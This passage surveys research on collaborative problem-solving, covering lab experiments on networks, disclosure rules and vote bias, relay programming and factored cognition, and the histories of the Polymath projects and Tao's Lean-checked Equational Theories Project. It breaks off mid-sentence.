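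Whether a group is worthwhile can depend on the complexity of the task. Almaatouq, Alsobay and colleagues (2022), in *Task complexity moderates group synergy*, compared groups with people working alone on tasks of varying complexity. Groups were as fast as the fastest individual and more efficient than the most efficient one on complex tasks, but not on simple ones.

Some networks, like the star, are built around one or a few central people. In *The benefits of network centralization for collective intelligence*, Shore, Bernstein and Jang (2019) tested seven networks with 1,620 people. Having a centre helped when information flowed both ways along each connection. It did not help in a one-way core-periphery network, which has a few central people and many at the edge. The researchers describe this structure as typical of groups that organise themselves online. An organiser whose summaries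 everyone reads may therefore also need to read what people at the edge write.

### Sharing during a contest or at the end

In the experiments so far, the experimenter decided what people shared and paid them to take part. In an open project, the rules on sharing may also affect who joins and how hard they work. Kevin Boudreau and Karim Lakhani studied this in a real programming contest on TopCoder, a website where programmers compete for prizes. The contest used a computational biology problem from a medical school. Joho the Blog's *Karim Lakhani on disclosure policies and innovation* (2014) reports that the contest ran for two weeks and that a computer scored every submission.

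*Cumulative Innovation & Open Disclosure of Intermediate Results* (Boudreau and Lakhani, 2013) matched 733 people on skill and then randomly assigned them to different disclosure rules for a contest. Intermediate disclosure let people see and reuse each other's solutions while the contest was still running, whereas final disclosure let them do so only once it was over.

More people took part under final disclosure than when participants could see each other's work, and they put in more effort. According to a summary by Innovation Growth Lab, a research organisation that collects trials of innovation policy, they also experimented more independently and tried a wider variety of approaches. But much of that effort went into approaches that were not very good, whereas participants who could see each other's work concentrated on the approaches that scored well.

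Reuse was common under intermediate disclosure. Many people, including some who submitted little themselves, looked at large numbers of other people's submissions. Scores rose smoothly and eventually clustered around the best performance, as Innovation Growth Lab reports, while under final disclosure they were less stable. So when people shared early, they did less work and made better use of it, but they searched more narrowly.

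Innovation Growth Lab concludes that intermediate disclosure is likely to be more useful when people already know an effective solution, and final disclosure when they do not. By that rule, much of alignment research would do better with final disclosure, because nobody has an effective solution yet. But the rule is based on one contest problem, where automatic scoring immediately showed everyone which approaches were good. People might not converge on an approach so quickly if they disagreed about the scores.

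Prizes may also explain some of the drop in participation. A programmer whose work is visible to rivals can lose the prize to someone who makes a small improvement to it. Contributors to a mathematics blog are not competing for cash, although they may worry about losing credit. If they care more about seeing the problem solved, early disclosure might even attract them, because they can see where to help.

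The contest also differs from the constant-contact condition in the route experiment. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that it may have been closer to their occasional-contact condition, which would help explain why people benefited from sharing. Programmers can spend hours on their own code before looking at anyone else's, even if everything is always available. Contributors to an open project can do the same, as long as they do not feel they have to follow every message.

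### What a first vote does

On many websites, people see what others thought of a comment before they judge it. Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor measured the effect of this in *Social Influence Bias* (2013). Over five months, they randomly assigned 101,281 comments on a social news website to receive a positive first vote, a negative one or none. Because the assignment was random, the comments in each group should have been equally good on average.

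The fake upvote made later readers 32% more likely to upvote the comment and raised its final score by an average of 25%. Readers tended to correct a fake downvote, so it had no comparable lasting effect. The bias depended on the subject of the discussion.

This matters for forums that rank posts by karma, because an early reader's mistake can affect which arguments later readers see. However, the experiment did not measure the quality of the comments, and a 25% higher score may not change the order much if the good comments are far ahead. The participants were also ordinary readers of a news site. People who know a subject well might pay less attention to the score, though that would need testing. As a simple precaution, forums could hide scores for the first day or so.

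### Ten minutes each

Many people who would like to help with a research problem have little time. AI safety researchers, however, became interested in very small contributions because Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, had proposed building capable AI systems out of many short pieces of reasoning, each simple enough for a person to do or check. The hope is that the combined system could solve harder problems than the person could, while still doing what the person intended. The approach works only if people can divide difficult thinking into short pieces without losing something essential.

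Buck Shlegeris, another AI safety researcher, proposed testing this with a game he called relay programming. The first player gets a difficult programming problem by email and has ten minutes to make progress. They then write the email that the next player receives, and the game continues with new players until someone solves the problem. Nobody gets a second turn, so anything a player has understood but not written down is lost.

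A player doesn't have to work on the problem directly. Someone early in the chain might list three possible approaches, ask later players to investigate one each and write a summary, and ask another to compare the summaries and choose an approach. Another player might spend all ten minutes making the notes shorter. The email therefore contains what the team knows and what it should do next.

The main drawback is the time players spend reading and writing notes. Suppose a problem would take one person five hours. If reading and writing notes took no time, thirty players working ten minutes each could solve it in the same total time. If each player spends three minutes reading and two minutes writing, only five minutes are left for the problem, so it takes sixty players and ten hours in total. This assumes that the notes stay short and that nobody misunderstands them.

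Before anyone had played the game, Shlegeris guessed that the slowdown from working in ten-minute turns would depend heavily on the task. He thought building the visible part of an app would take less than twice as long, because the steps come in an obvious order. He thought translating a complicated English sentence into idiomatic French without translation tools might be impossible, however many people took part.

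The research organisation Ought studied the same question, which it called factored cognition, and had people pass problems along through written notes in this way. A relay is informative mainly when compared with one person working on the same problem without interruption. A relay may fail because the problem can't be divided, because it was too hard for those players, or because one set of notes was bad. A success is easier to interpret, because it shows that at least that problem can be divided.

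Open projects are usually less strict than a relay, because contributors can come back, ask what somebody meant and get to know the problem over several weeks. An open project could therefore do well with small contributions even if a relay on the same problem failed, as long as a few people stayed long enough to remember what the notes left out.

### Groups that include an AI system

A person working with an AI system may need fewer colleagues. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested this in *The Cybernetic Teammate* (2025) with 776 professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble. They randomly assigned people to work on real product development problems alone or in pairs, with or without generative AI. People working alone with AI produced solutions about as good as those of pairs without it.

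AI also reduced the differences between specialists. Without it, research and development staff tended to propose technical solutions and commercial staff tended to propose commercial ones, but both groups proposed a more balanced mixture when they used it. This could weaken Gowers's argument about small tricks. If everyone can get the same tricks from the same AI system, a crowd adds less, and its members may also become more alike.

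The experiment used the AI systems of 2024, which were much weaker than those of late 2026, and human judges rated the solutions. It also compared individuals with pairs, so it doesn't show what happens when hundreds of people and AI systems work on one problem. Checking contributions could become the main difficulty in such a project, because an AI system can write them much faster than people can read them.

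### From minutes to years

All the main experiments on sharing used problems with scores that the experimenters could calculate.

| Task | People | Time on one problem | What participants learned about their answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desert map | Groups of 16 | 15 rounds | Earnings after each round |
| Attack puzzle | Groups of 16 | 25 minutes | Nothing certain during the game |
| Remedy game | Groups of 6 | 72 attempts of 25 seconds | Score after each attempt |
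| City route | Groups of 3 | Up to about 14 minutes | Length of each route |
| Biology contest | 733 in total | 2 weeks | Automatic score for each submission |

Without a score, people don't know which answer is best, so they can't copy it. They may instead copy the most popular answer or the one from the most respected person. In Barkoczi and Galesic's simulations, a change of that kind was enough to reverse which network did better. The attack puzzle comes closest to research because players had to judge their theories for themselves, but the experimenters still knew the solution and had made sure the clues led to it.

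Over several years, people also change in ways they can't in 25 minutes. They learn new methods, become attached to their own ideas, find other jobs and lose interest. An open project has to replace the people who leave and bring newcomers up to date, while most of these experiments kept the same group throughout. Only the biology contest gave much evidence about who chooses to take part, and its participants could win money.

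The advice to work apart and then meet has the same difficulty with time. In the route experiment, people with occasional contact worked apart for at most 100 seconds before seeing each other's work again. Alignment researchers would have to find out for themselves how long the equivalent period is in their work, which could be a week or a year.

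## Records of open mathematics projects run on blogs and wikis

People in Polymath projects worked for months on research problems, whereas most of the laboratory groups had minutes or hours.

### Polymath1

On 1 February 2009 Gowers opened the discussion of his first problem, the density Hales-Jewett theorem, which can be pictured as a fact about noughts and crosses. On the ordinary board you can fill six of the nine squares without completing a line, by leaving one diagonal empty. The theorem is that filling any fixed fraction of the cells, even one in a thousand, must complete a line once the board has enough dimensions.

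According to Scientific American's *Problem Solved, LOL* (2010), mathematicians had known since 1991 that this was true, but the proof used sophisticated tools from another branch of mathematics. Gowers wanted a more elementary proof for boards three cells wide, or an explanation of why his approach to finding one was unlikely to work.

Comments soon arrived at more than twenty a day. *But this is blog maths and we're free to make up conventions* (Barany, 2010), a sociological study of the project, describes how the participants kept track of them. Gowers promoted numbering each comment so that later ones could refer to it. When he and Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, divided the discussion among several posts on their two blogs, they started the numbers in each post at a new multiple of 100. Gowers once announced "Got it!" just before a lecture and promised the details an hour later,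 as comment 812 if nobody else had posted by then.

Nielsen set up a wiki in the second week for background, notation and longer arguments. Barany thinks participants used it less during the research than they could have. They relied more on Gowers and Tao, who commented often, summarised what had happened and said which ideas looked promising.

Cranshaw and Kittur (2011), in *The polymath project*, used the wiki's timeline of milestones and the links between comments to identify the most important contributors. They defined leaders as people who summarised progress, judged relevance, suggested next steps and contributed a lot to the proof. Gowers and Tao stood out as leaders, and there was possibly a third. A small number of people wrote most of the content, but almost everyone contributed something influential. Senior mathematicians' comments were no more important on average than other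 people's.

The work divided well into two parts. Gowers led the attempts at a general proof, and Tao led the search for exact values on boards with few dimensions. Attempts to divide either part further mostly failed, apart from a reading group that Tao started on the background material.

Less than six weeks after the start, Gowers declared success. The participants had outlined a proof of the full theorem, for boards of any width, using a different approach from the one he had proposed. In March, Nielsen reported more than 1,000 mathematical comments. By then another mathematician, Tim Austin, had released a further proof that he said depended on the project. Writing the paper took about six months because the argument was scattered across hundreds of comments. *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading mathematics journal, published it in 2012.

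Scientific American called the project a bit of a disappointment as an experiment in mass participation, noting that its core was just six people, all professional mathematicians. Most of the core had joined very early. Cranshaw and Kittur suspected that the technical discussion soon became too hard for newcomers to join, and recommended telling them what to read, which tasks they could take on and what background they needed.

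Many people may not have heard about Polymath1 in time. Barany had a mathematics degree, was studying in Cambridge while the project ran, and had visited Tao's blog before, but he did not learn of the project until July.

The blog also affected which ideas people pursued. Ideas that fitted into a comment or a table did well, while others risked failing because contributors could not explain them. Only the hosts could correct a posted comment, so formulas that came out wrong often went uncorrected. For example, the software changed the "8)" in "(48)" into an emoji with sunglasses. After a long discussion and a poll, Gowers enabled direct replies to comments, which made it easier to see which ideas had attracted attention.

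### The rules and what they were for

Gowers started with twelve ground rules and had fifteen by the launch. The polymath blog's *General polymath rules* adapted them for later projects, and members of the forum LessWrong tried them on AI safety problems in 2014.

The best-known rule is that a comment should be a "quantum of progress". It should contain a new insight, which can be a reason why an approach fails, and be simple enough for others to absorb without a struggle. Contributors should post once they reach a point where somebody else could take over. *Massively Collaborative Mathematics* (Rehmeyer, 2010) reports that Gowers hoped the group could then solve the problem without any one person having to think all that hard.

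Gowers asked participants not to write anything that required calculations on paper, so that they wouldn't do much of the work in private. Barany found that they treated this as a guiding principle more than a strict rule. Under the later version, participants may think alone for a long time if they need to, especially near the end of a project, but they are asked to tell the others and to report what happened even if they fail. Another participant may know something that saves them the effort.

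The later version seems better, given that groups with occasional contact did better than groups with constant contact in the route-finding experiment. Emmanuel Kowalski, a number theorist who later joined Polymath8, found it hard to follow a fast blog discussion for more than a few days. Kloumann, Tan and colleagues also suggest in *Internet Collaboration on Extremely Difficult Problems* that rapid posting may have made the collaboration less natural than ordinary research, in which people spend longer periods thinking alone.

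The rules explicitly allow tentative, incomplete and even incorrect ideas. Mathematicians often make progress by ruling out plausible approaches, and the way an approach fails can point to a better one. Without this rule, people would probably spend days checking an idea before posting it, and would stop posting small comments.

Each project had two discussions, one for research and one for questions about how the project was going. Casual participants could ask for an explanation in the second without interrupting the research.

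The blog's voting system worked less well. A thumbs-up was supposed to mean that a comment was useful, and a thumbs-down that it needed work, but readers also used the votes to show which comments they liked. Tao replaced the thumbs with a tick and a cross. One reader pointed out that a handful of votes means little if nobody knows how many people read the comment.

### What people wrote in the comments

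Tao also ran four "mini-polymaths", in which people followed similar rules to solve a problem from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Martin and Pease (2013), in *Mathematical practice, crowdsourcing, and social machines*, classified all 174 comments from the third, in which 27 people solved the problem in 74 minutes.

| Main activity | Share of comments |
|---|---|
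| Examples and counterexamples | 33% |
| Conjectures | 20% |
| Proof strategies | 14% |
| New or borrowed concepts | 10% |
| Clarification, cross-references and social remarks | 23% |

Only about a quarter of the comments developed the proof or the concepts it needed, but the examples people gave were also useful. The problem called the process a windmill, and some people pictured a sail that sticks out on one side of the pivot, whereas the line in the problem extends in both directions. Their misunderstanding came to light when they found apparent counterexamples to the statement they were supposed to prove.

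Research projects contain many dead ends. Varshney's *Toward a Comparative Cognitive History* (2012) analysed a map of the references between Polymath1 comments. The largest connected group had 299 comments, and many of the smaller groups were lines of thought that led nowhere.

It is also hard to tell which comments will matter. Kloumann and colleagues tested whether an algorithm could pick out the comments that participants had marked as highlights. It did better than chance and about as well as graduate students in applied mathematics. Features of the comment itself were more informative than others' reactions to it. This is a little discouraging for a forum that ranks posts by readers' votes, although replies on a mathematics blog are not the same as votes.

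CrowdMath, a programme in which high school and undergraduate students work on unsolved problems in an open forum with mentors, provides a more direct test of the small-comment rule. Muckatira, Geneson and colleagues (2026), in *CrowdMath*, traced 164 results from 2016 to 2025 back to the posts that contributed to them. Of these results, 81 (49%) drew on a single post. The median was two posts and the maximum was 25.

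In about half of these cases, one person posted a complete proof without the group building it up in small steps. The discussion may still have helped, because someone can learn from a thread without using any particular post in it. The dataset includes only completed results, so it leaves out problems that many people made partial progress on but nobody finished.

### Polymath8 and the gaps between primes

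In May 2013 Yitang Zhang, who had published little in the area for more than a decade, proved that infinitely many pairs of neighbouring primes are at most 70,000,000 apart. Nobody had proved a fixed bound of any size before. The twin prime conjecture, which says that infinitely many pairs of primes are 2 apart, is the strongest possible version of this result.

Zhang's argument uses patterns of numbers such as (0, 2, 6). Adding the same number n to each entry gives n, n + 2 and n + 6, which can all be prime, as with 5, 7 and 11. The pattern (0, 2, 4) doesn't work, because one of n, n + 2 and n + 4 is always divisible by 3. Mathematicians call a pattern admissible if no prime always divides at least one of the resulting numbers. Zhang proved that for an admissible pattern with 3,500,000 entries, infinitely many n give at least two primes. Those two primes differ by at most the width of the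 pattern, so the width bounds the gap.

There were therefore two ways to improve the bound. One was to find a narrower pattern with the same number of entries. The other was to show that the argument works for patterns with fewer entries, which was harder and required working through the details of Zhang's proof.

People began doing this before there was a project. Scott Morrison wrote a blog post with a small improvement, others added more in the comments, and on 4 June the participants turned the discussion into Polymath8. The Polymath retrospective gives the successive bounds:

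| Bound on the gap | How people reached it |
|---|---|
| 70,000,000 | Zhang's original proof |
| 63,374,611 | Mark Lewko replaced one crude estimate, in a passing comment on a website |
| 59,874,594 | Trudgian made another small change, in a short preprint |
| 59,470,640 | Morrison used a computer to find a narrower pattern |
| 58,885,998 | Tao applied an older idea about patterns |
| 48,112,378 | Participants reduced the entries needed to 2,947,442 |
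| about 390,000 | They improved a function in the proof, which reduced the entries to 34,429 |
| about 280,000 | They used and corrected a preprint by Janos Pintz |
| under 7,000 | They combined many improvements by the end of June |
| 4,680 | They reduced the entries to 632, ending the first phase |
| 600 | James Maynard found a different method, working outside the project |
| 246 | Maynard and the others improved his method in a second phase |

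By the middle of June the participants had formed five loosely connected groups, which Tao compared to a factory production line. Two groups improved different estimates in Zhang's proof. A third combined their results into a statement about how primes are distributed, a fourth worked out how many entries a pattern needed given that statement, and the fifth looked for the narrowest pattern of that size. Each improvement went to the next group, and for several weeks the bound fell daily.

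The bound helped organise this work because everyone could see whether a change had made a difference. It also let people cooperate without understanding one another's mathematics. The fifth group needed only the number of entries from the fourth, and a computer could check whether a proposed pattern was admissible. Andrew Sutherland, an MIT researcher who worked mainly in another area, joined because finding narrow patterns was a self-contained problem that suited his methods.

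The project was also fun. Tao had intended to return to his own research, but ten minutes of work could briefly give him the world record. Participants competed to add narrower patterns to a public database, and colleagues outside the project asked them for the latest number.

Contributors brought the project work that might otherwise have stayed private. Philippe Michel and three colleagues had a better way to obtain one of the estimates. Michel thought that without the project they would probably never have published such a technical improvement and would have forgotten about it. Thomas Engelsma offered a collection of patterns he had computed more than ten years earlier.

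However, the participants were mostly improving one argument. Maynard had read some of their posts but stayed away from anything too close to the project to avoid competing with it. He returned to an idea from several months earlier and found a way to reach a bound of 600 without the new estimates of prime distribution, which were the hardest part of both Zhang's proof and the first phase of Polymath8. Tao had begun to reach similar conclusions on his own. As in the programming contest, seeing what worked may have led people to search more narrowly.

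The group responded well to Maynard's result. He and the group published separately, then worked together. The estimates from the first phase proved hard to combine with his method, so they worked mainly on improving the method, at first by running his calculations faster and on more powerful computers.

The production line also made the final proof hard for any one person to check. The first paper was 163 pages before revision. Wouter Castryck, who had worked on the patterns, felt somewhat uncomfortable as a "coauthor" because he had not grasped every detail. Kowalski checked the whole text line by line and found one minor mathematical mistake, and the referees later found a few more. Kowalski thought that a similar paper could have serious problems without someone like Tao to guide it.

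### Time, credit and public mistakes

Polymath8 was easy to join for an hour, but many participants worked on it for months. Tao put aside a long research project, and Sutherland spent most of a summer on Polymath8. Michel checked the blog during a thesis defence. Maynard was surprised by how much time he spent, though he could fit the work into short periods while travelling.

People without permanent jobs took a larger risk. Pace Nielsen, an assistant professor without tenure, joined assuming that the time might not count toward his tenure decision. He pointed out that involvement ranged from a few comments to full co-authorship, with many levels in between and no clear line dividing them. Maynard, who had no permanent position, also expected that hiring committees might give him little credit for the project. He accepted this because the project was so close to his earlier work, and he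 made sure to keep working on other things.

The Polymath papers appeared under a pseudonym because the organisers saw no objective way to measure each person's share. Gergely Harcos, a professor in Budapest, said some colleagues thought people should not put too much effort into such papers. Yet his part in Polymath8 got far more attention than his other work.

Gowers had hoped that dated comments would protect people from being scooped. In 2017 a supervisor wrote on the polymath blog that two people had benefited from a recent project's online discussion and then published a paper under the project's title, and that nobody else got credit. The supervisor hesitated to encourage a PhD student to take part. Tao replied that the public record can establish who had an idea first, and that experts who follow a project recognise its contributors.

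Making mistakes in public also took courage. Acquaintances told Pace Nielsen that they were impressed by his bravery, and until then he had not realised how many people were reading. Harcos posted several supposed proofs of a statement that turned out to be false. He and Nielsen both thought the experience was worthwhile. Maynard said he had been more willing to post unfinished ideas because he was unaware of the audience, and he thought some of them were more useful than polished versions would have been a few days later.

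Eight of the ten people who wrote for the Polymath8 retrospective had been active participants, so their accounts probably make the project look more welcoming than it was to people who tried to follow it and gave up. Andrew Gibson, one of the two observers, was an undergraduate who learned a great deal but stayed quiet because he had nothing to contribute.

### Did the crowd make the core more productive?

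In *A collaborative path to scientific discovery* (2021), Gargiulo, Castaldo and colleagues analysed every post they could collect from five projects that had led to a peer-reviewed publication.

| Project | Problem | Posts | Contributors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polymath1 | Density Hales-Jewett theorem | 1,867 | 118 |
| Polymath4 | Finding primes without using randomness | 545 | 63 |
| Polymath5 | Erdős discrepancy problem | 2,586 | 107 |
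| Polymath8 | Gaps between primes | 3,363 | 199 |
| Polymath15 | Bounding the de Bruijn-Newman constant | 1,021 | 57 |

In four of the projects, the most active 10% of contributors wrote about 80% of the posts. In Polymath4, the most active 20% wrote that share. Polymath8 had 199 contributors, so about twenty people wrote most of its posts, which agrees with Tao's estimate of a dozen or two active participants. The others posted once or a few times. Kloumann and colleagues found that activity was more concentrated in the research projects than in the mini-polymaths, perhaps because more people can contribute to an Olympiad problem.

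Gargiulo and colleagues compared the number of people who posted each day with the number of posts, averaging both over seven days. The number of posts grew roughly as the number of people to the power of 1.46. At that rate, when the number of people doubles, the number of posts rises 2.75-fold and each person writes about 38% more. The exponent ranged from 1.22 in Polymath4 to 1.65 in Polymath8. Core members also posted more on days when more occasional contributors were active, and the researchers concluded that occasional contributors make the core more productive.

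The correlation between core and peripheral activity does not establish that the periphery stimulates the core, though it may. An announced breakthrough gives both groups more to talk about, so their activity rises together even if neither affects the other. A lively discussion among the core could also attract visitors. Gargiulo and colleagues found that core members mostly replied to one another, as did people on the periphery, which makes it less likely that the periphery was stimulating the core directly. An organiser could test whether the periphery affects the core by advertising a project in randomly chosen weeks and seeing whether the core then did more.

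The number of posts is also a poor measure of progress, because people may post thirty comments trying to understand a confusing argument and none about a clear one.

### Measuring who changed the direction

To find out who brought in new ideas, Gargiulo and colleagues made a dictionary of 25,035 mathematical terms, mostly from the titles of Wikipedia pages, and listed the terms in each post. The similarity of two posts is the number of terms they share divided by the number that appear in either post. If one post mentions primes, sieves and graphs, and another mentions primes, sieves and matrices, they share two of four terms, so their similarity is 0.5.

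Each post then receives two averages. The first, ν, is its similarity to all earlier posts, with less weight on those from long before. The second, ξ, is its similarity to all later posts. The innovation index is −ξ log ν, which is high when a post differs from what came before and resembles what came after. Three invented posts show how it works:

| Post | Similarity to earlier posts (ν) | Similarity to later posts (ξ) | Innovation index |
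|---|---|---|---|
| Introduces terms that others take up | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Continues a popular topic | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| Introduces terms that others ignore | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

Gargiulo and colleagues called the top quarter of posts in each project innovative and checked whether any group wrote more of them than expected from its total number of posts. The most active contributors did so in Polymath1, Polymath4 and Polymath8, the next most active group in Polymath15, and peripheral contributors in Polymath5. They concluded that activity alone does not predict who the main innovators will be, and that a single post by an occasional participant can change the direction of the work.

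The index measures vocabulary, however, so its scores may not reflect mathematical importance. It gives a high score to a mistaken idea that occupies everyone for a month and a low score to a decisive step that uses only familiar terms. It also cannot distinguish a post that changed the discussion from one that happened to mention a topic shortly before everyone moved on to it.

There is evidence that occasional contributors are sometimes very valuable. In Polymath1, Cranshaw and Kittur found that some people who commented only a few times made very important contributions. In Polymath8, an error term that had been negligible began to cause trouble. Pintz, who had been following the project from outside, sent the participants a much better way to handle it, and the number of entries needed fell almost immediately from about 6,000 to about 5,000. Pintz was an expert whose earlier work Zhang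 had built on, so this is evidence for letting outsiders contribute, but not for the value of amateurs.

### Checking Deolalikar's proof

In August 2010 Vinay Deolalikar released a paper claiming to prove that P is not equal to NP. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly, and NP is the class of problems whose solutions it can check quickly. Whether the two classes are the same is one of the most famous questions in computer science, and experts found the paper plausible enough to take seriously.

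Senior researchers organised a public check of Deolalikar's paper, coordinated from the blog of the computer scientist Richard Lipton. By 10 August the Polymath wiki had a page for collecting findings. The check worked much like a Polymath project, though it was not officially one. Participants reached a strong consensus that the errors probably could not be repaired, and Martin and Pease report that Deolalikar withdrew the paper.

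Checking a doubtful proof may suit a crowd better than finding a new proof. People can examine different parts independently, and one serious error is enough to reject the argument. Confirming a proof is harder because every step has to be right, which is why Kowalski's line-by-line check of Polymath8 took so much work.

The speed also depended on the problem's fame. Many of the people best able to judge the paper wanted to know at once whether it was right. A newcomer's argument about an obscure question would probably not get even one careful reader.

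### Projects that stalled

The Polymath wiki lists sixteen numbered projects between 2009 and 2018, and Gargiulo and colleagues counted six that had led to a peer-reviewed publication. Among the others, the wiki gives a proposal date but no launch for Polymath6, Polymath12 and Polymath13. There were attempts to relaunch Polymath2 after a year, and Polymath11 ended in 2017 after about a year with no published result listed. By contrast, participants in Polymath14 solved its problem in five days.

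A project can publish results without reaching its goal. Polymath4 set out to improve on the fastest known method of its kind for finding primes. It did not beat that method, but it published a modest partial result. Polymath5 had gone quiet by the end of 2012 without solving its problem, but its results helped to solve it in 2015. Polymath7 stalled, but another mathematician used ideas from it in a separate paper. Working in public lets others use unfinished work, which usually stays in somebody's notebook when a closed team abandons it.

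According to the Polymath retrospective, several failed projects began as intensely as the successful ones. They then ran into obstacles that nobody could overcome, and attention fell until too few people were left to continue. Barany similarly thought that later projects succeeded or failed depending on whether organisers and contributors kept participating. But people also leave because the mathematics is stuck, so low participation may be as much a result of failure as a cause.

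Most research on Polymath concentrates on the successful projects, which is a serious problem. Cranshaw and Kittur studied Polymath1, and Gargiulo and colleagues studied only projects that led to publications. Strong leaders, a small core of contributors and an enthusiastic start may be just as common among the projects that failed. If so, they do not explain why the others succeeded.

The two best-known successes also began unusually close to a solution. In Polymath1 everyone already knew the theorem was true, and in Polymath8 Zhang had provided a working proof to improve. Sutherland thought Polymath8 was a good candidate because the problem was famous, progress was easy to measure, the work split into nearly independent parts and it had a very capable leader, but he added that these conditions might not all be necessary. A better test would be to follow every proposed project from its first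 week, including those that almost nobody joined, and check which of these conditions the successful ones met.

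## Records of projects where a computer checks every contribution

The final proof in Polymath8 was so long that some contributors did not understand every detail. In the Equational Theories Project, which Terence Tao launched on 25 September 2024, a proof assistant checked the work. By April 2025, more than fifty people around the world had used it to answer about 22 million mathematical questions.

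### When one law implies another

The questions concern operations that combine two things into one, as addition does with numbers. Here x ◇ y means the result of combining x and y. An operation may obey laws such as the commutative law, x ◇ y = y ◇ x, which means the order doesn't matter, and the associative law, x ◇ (y ◇ z) = (x ◇ y) ◇ z, which means the grouping doesn't matter. A magma is a set with one such operation, which need not obey any law.

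One law implies another if every magma that obeys the first also obeys the second. A single counterexample disproves an implication. If x ◇ y is the average of x and y, the operation obeys the commutative law, but 0 ◇ (0 ◇ 4) is 1 and (0 ◇ 0) ◇ 4 is 2, so the commutative law does not imply the associative law. Joining strings of letters shows that the reverse is also false, because "a", "b" and "c" make "abc" however they are grouped, but "ab" is not "ba". The constant law, x ◇ y = z ◇ w, makes every combination equal, so it implies both the commutative and associative laws.

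*The Equational Theories Project* (Bolan, Breitner and colleagues, 2025) describes an effort to determine which of the 4,694 simplest laws, those that use the operation at most four times, imply which others. Each law might imply any of the other 4,693, giving 22,028,942 possible implications. No program can settle every question of this kind, so the participants needed different methods for different parts of the list. The organisers chose this goal partly because it suited a large group, so the project's success is weak evidence about problems that are harder to divide.

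### From a chat message to a checked proof

In a Polymath project, people read and judge every contribution, which would not have been practical for 22 million statements. Tao (2025), in *The Equational Theories Project*, a set of slides, describes a "standard" recipe that had emerged for writing large proofs in Lean. It combines a shared code repository, an open forum and a blueprint, which is a document that sets out the argument in ordinary mathematical language and breaks it into small lemmas. The project adapted this recipe to questions that nobody had answered:

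1. People discussed ideas on Zulip, a chat server, with a separate thread for each topic.
2. Organisers turned the ideas into tasks on GitHub, a website for sharing code.
3. A contributor claimed a task by commenting on it. A script made sure that only one person held each task, and people could give tasks back.
4. The contributor wrote the proof in Lean, sometimes after working it out in the blueprint.
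5. They submitted it as a pull request, a proposed change to the shared files. Lean checked the proof automatically, and two further programs checked it again in case something had slipped past.
6. Maintainers reviewed the submission and merged it into the main files.

In an earlier Lean project, Tao had posted lists of tasks and recorded by hand who was working on each. Automating this gave the organisers more time to help contributors and review their work. A project to write a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean has since adopted the same method.

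Teams normally write a blueprint at the start, from a proof they already have, and use it to hand out the lemmas. This project had no proof to start from, so the participants wrote the blueprint as they went along and used it to record their techniques. They built web pages to show the remaining work, which updated with every change to the repository.

Contributors to the Equational Theories Project could also post claims that Lean had not yet checked. The project's public page distinguishes "proven" claims from "conjectured" ones, so people could share a result early without anyone mistaking it for an established one.

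### Which jobs stayed with people

| Job | In a Polymath project | In the Equational Theories Project |
|---|---|---|
| Check each step of a proof | Participants | Lean |
| Combine separate results | Organisers and other participants | Programs |
| Keep track of progress | Organisers' summaries and a wiki | Programs, plus the main organiser's log |
| Stop people duplicating work | Discussion | A script |
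| Choose the goal and the tasks | Organisers, with participants' suggestions | Organisers, with participants' suggestions |
| Check that statements mean what people intended | Participants | Maintainers |
| Explain the results | Organisers and other participants | Organisers and other participants |

If someone typed a law with a bracket in the wrong place, Lean could correctly verify a proof about the wrong law. Maintainers therefore had to review the definitions and theorem statements themselves.

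They also had to maintain the software around Lean. To save computing time, participants wrote only a core set of results in Lean and used ordinary programs to derive the rest. Nobody had formally verified those programs or the scripts that ran the checks. Bolan and colleagues point out that a simple programming error could have produced many false conjectures and misdirected contributors.

Maintainers welcomed newcomers, created tasks, repaired scripts and helped people who were stuck. Bolan and colleagues compare them to the senior researchers on a large experiment, who need to understand the whole project but spend most of their time managing it. The project started with too few maintainers. Participants developed a theory of one kind of magma before noticing that Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, already had it. By then, switching seemed like too much work. Bolan and colleagues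 recommend setting up a team of maintainers before inviting contributors.

Automatic checking removed one of the main burdens on a project's organisers, but it created other work that needed both mathematicians and software engineers. It also made help from strangers easier to accept. Two days after the launch, Carlini (2024), in *Resolving >60% of cases with non-implications automatically*, offered counterexamples to more than 60% of all the cases. He wrote that he was not a mathematician and might be "terribly misguided", and he asked if somebody else could put the examples into Lean because he did not know how. A program could test the counterexamples, whereas an organiser who had to check them by hand might have hesitated to spend an afternoon on such a message. Carlini became one of the paper's 34 named authors.

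Naming authors also differs from the practice in the Polymath papers, which used a pseudonym. One of the 34 authors, Pace Nielsen, had also taken part in Polymath8. Another, Marco Petracci, wrote a master's thesis focused on the formal proof of a single refutation.

### Most of the answers came quickly

The participants could derive most of the true implications from others, because if law A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C. For example, 1,496 of the laws hold only in magmas with a single element, so they all imply one another. That makes more than 2.2 million implications, but a loop of 1,496 proofs, each showing that one law implies the next, would be enough to establish them all. In total, about 8.2 million implications were true, and only 10,657 of them needed a direct proof.

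A single magma could also refute many implications at once. One that obeys 100 of the laws and breaks the other 4,594 refutes 459,400 implications. Participants tested every magma with up to four elements and found 524 that together refuted 13.6 million of the 13.9 million false implications.

Three weeks after the launch, only 362 implications remained unsettled. Settling these took another six months, until 14 April 2025. About two dozen false implications needed delicate constructions of their own. The hardest to refute was the claim that law 1729 implies law 817. The refutation took several months to find and formalise, and the final proof has more than 4,000 lines of Lean by several contributors.

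Bolan and colleagues attribute the success of the Equational Theories Project partly to a clear goal with numerical measures of progress, and partly to separate tasks that people could do without understanding the rest. Polymath8 had similar advantages, but its mathematics was much harder to learn. For the Equational Theories Project, a general familiarity with abstract algebra was enough, and people could start with the easy cases. A method that failed on a hard implication might still settle several easier ones, so less work was wasted.

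### The last question about finite magmas

Some implications hold in every finite magma but fail in an infinite one, so the participants also tried to settle all the implications for finite magmas. When the paper appeared in December 2025, only one implication and its mirror image were still open. No one had determined whether law 677, x = y ◇ (x ◇ ((y ◇ x) ◇ y)), implies law 255, x = ((x ◇ x) ◇ x) ◇ x, in finite magmas.

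The public record of this work begins with Tao (2024), in *FINITE*, a chat thread he opened on 5 December 2024. Two days later, Jose Brox posted a computer-generated proof that law 255 would follow under an extra condition. Tao asked for a version that people could understand. Matthew Bolan picked out the main step, and six minutes later Tao posted a simpler argument:

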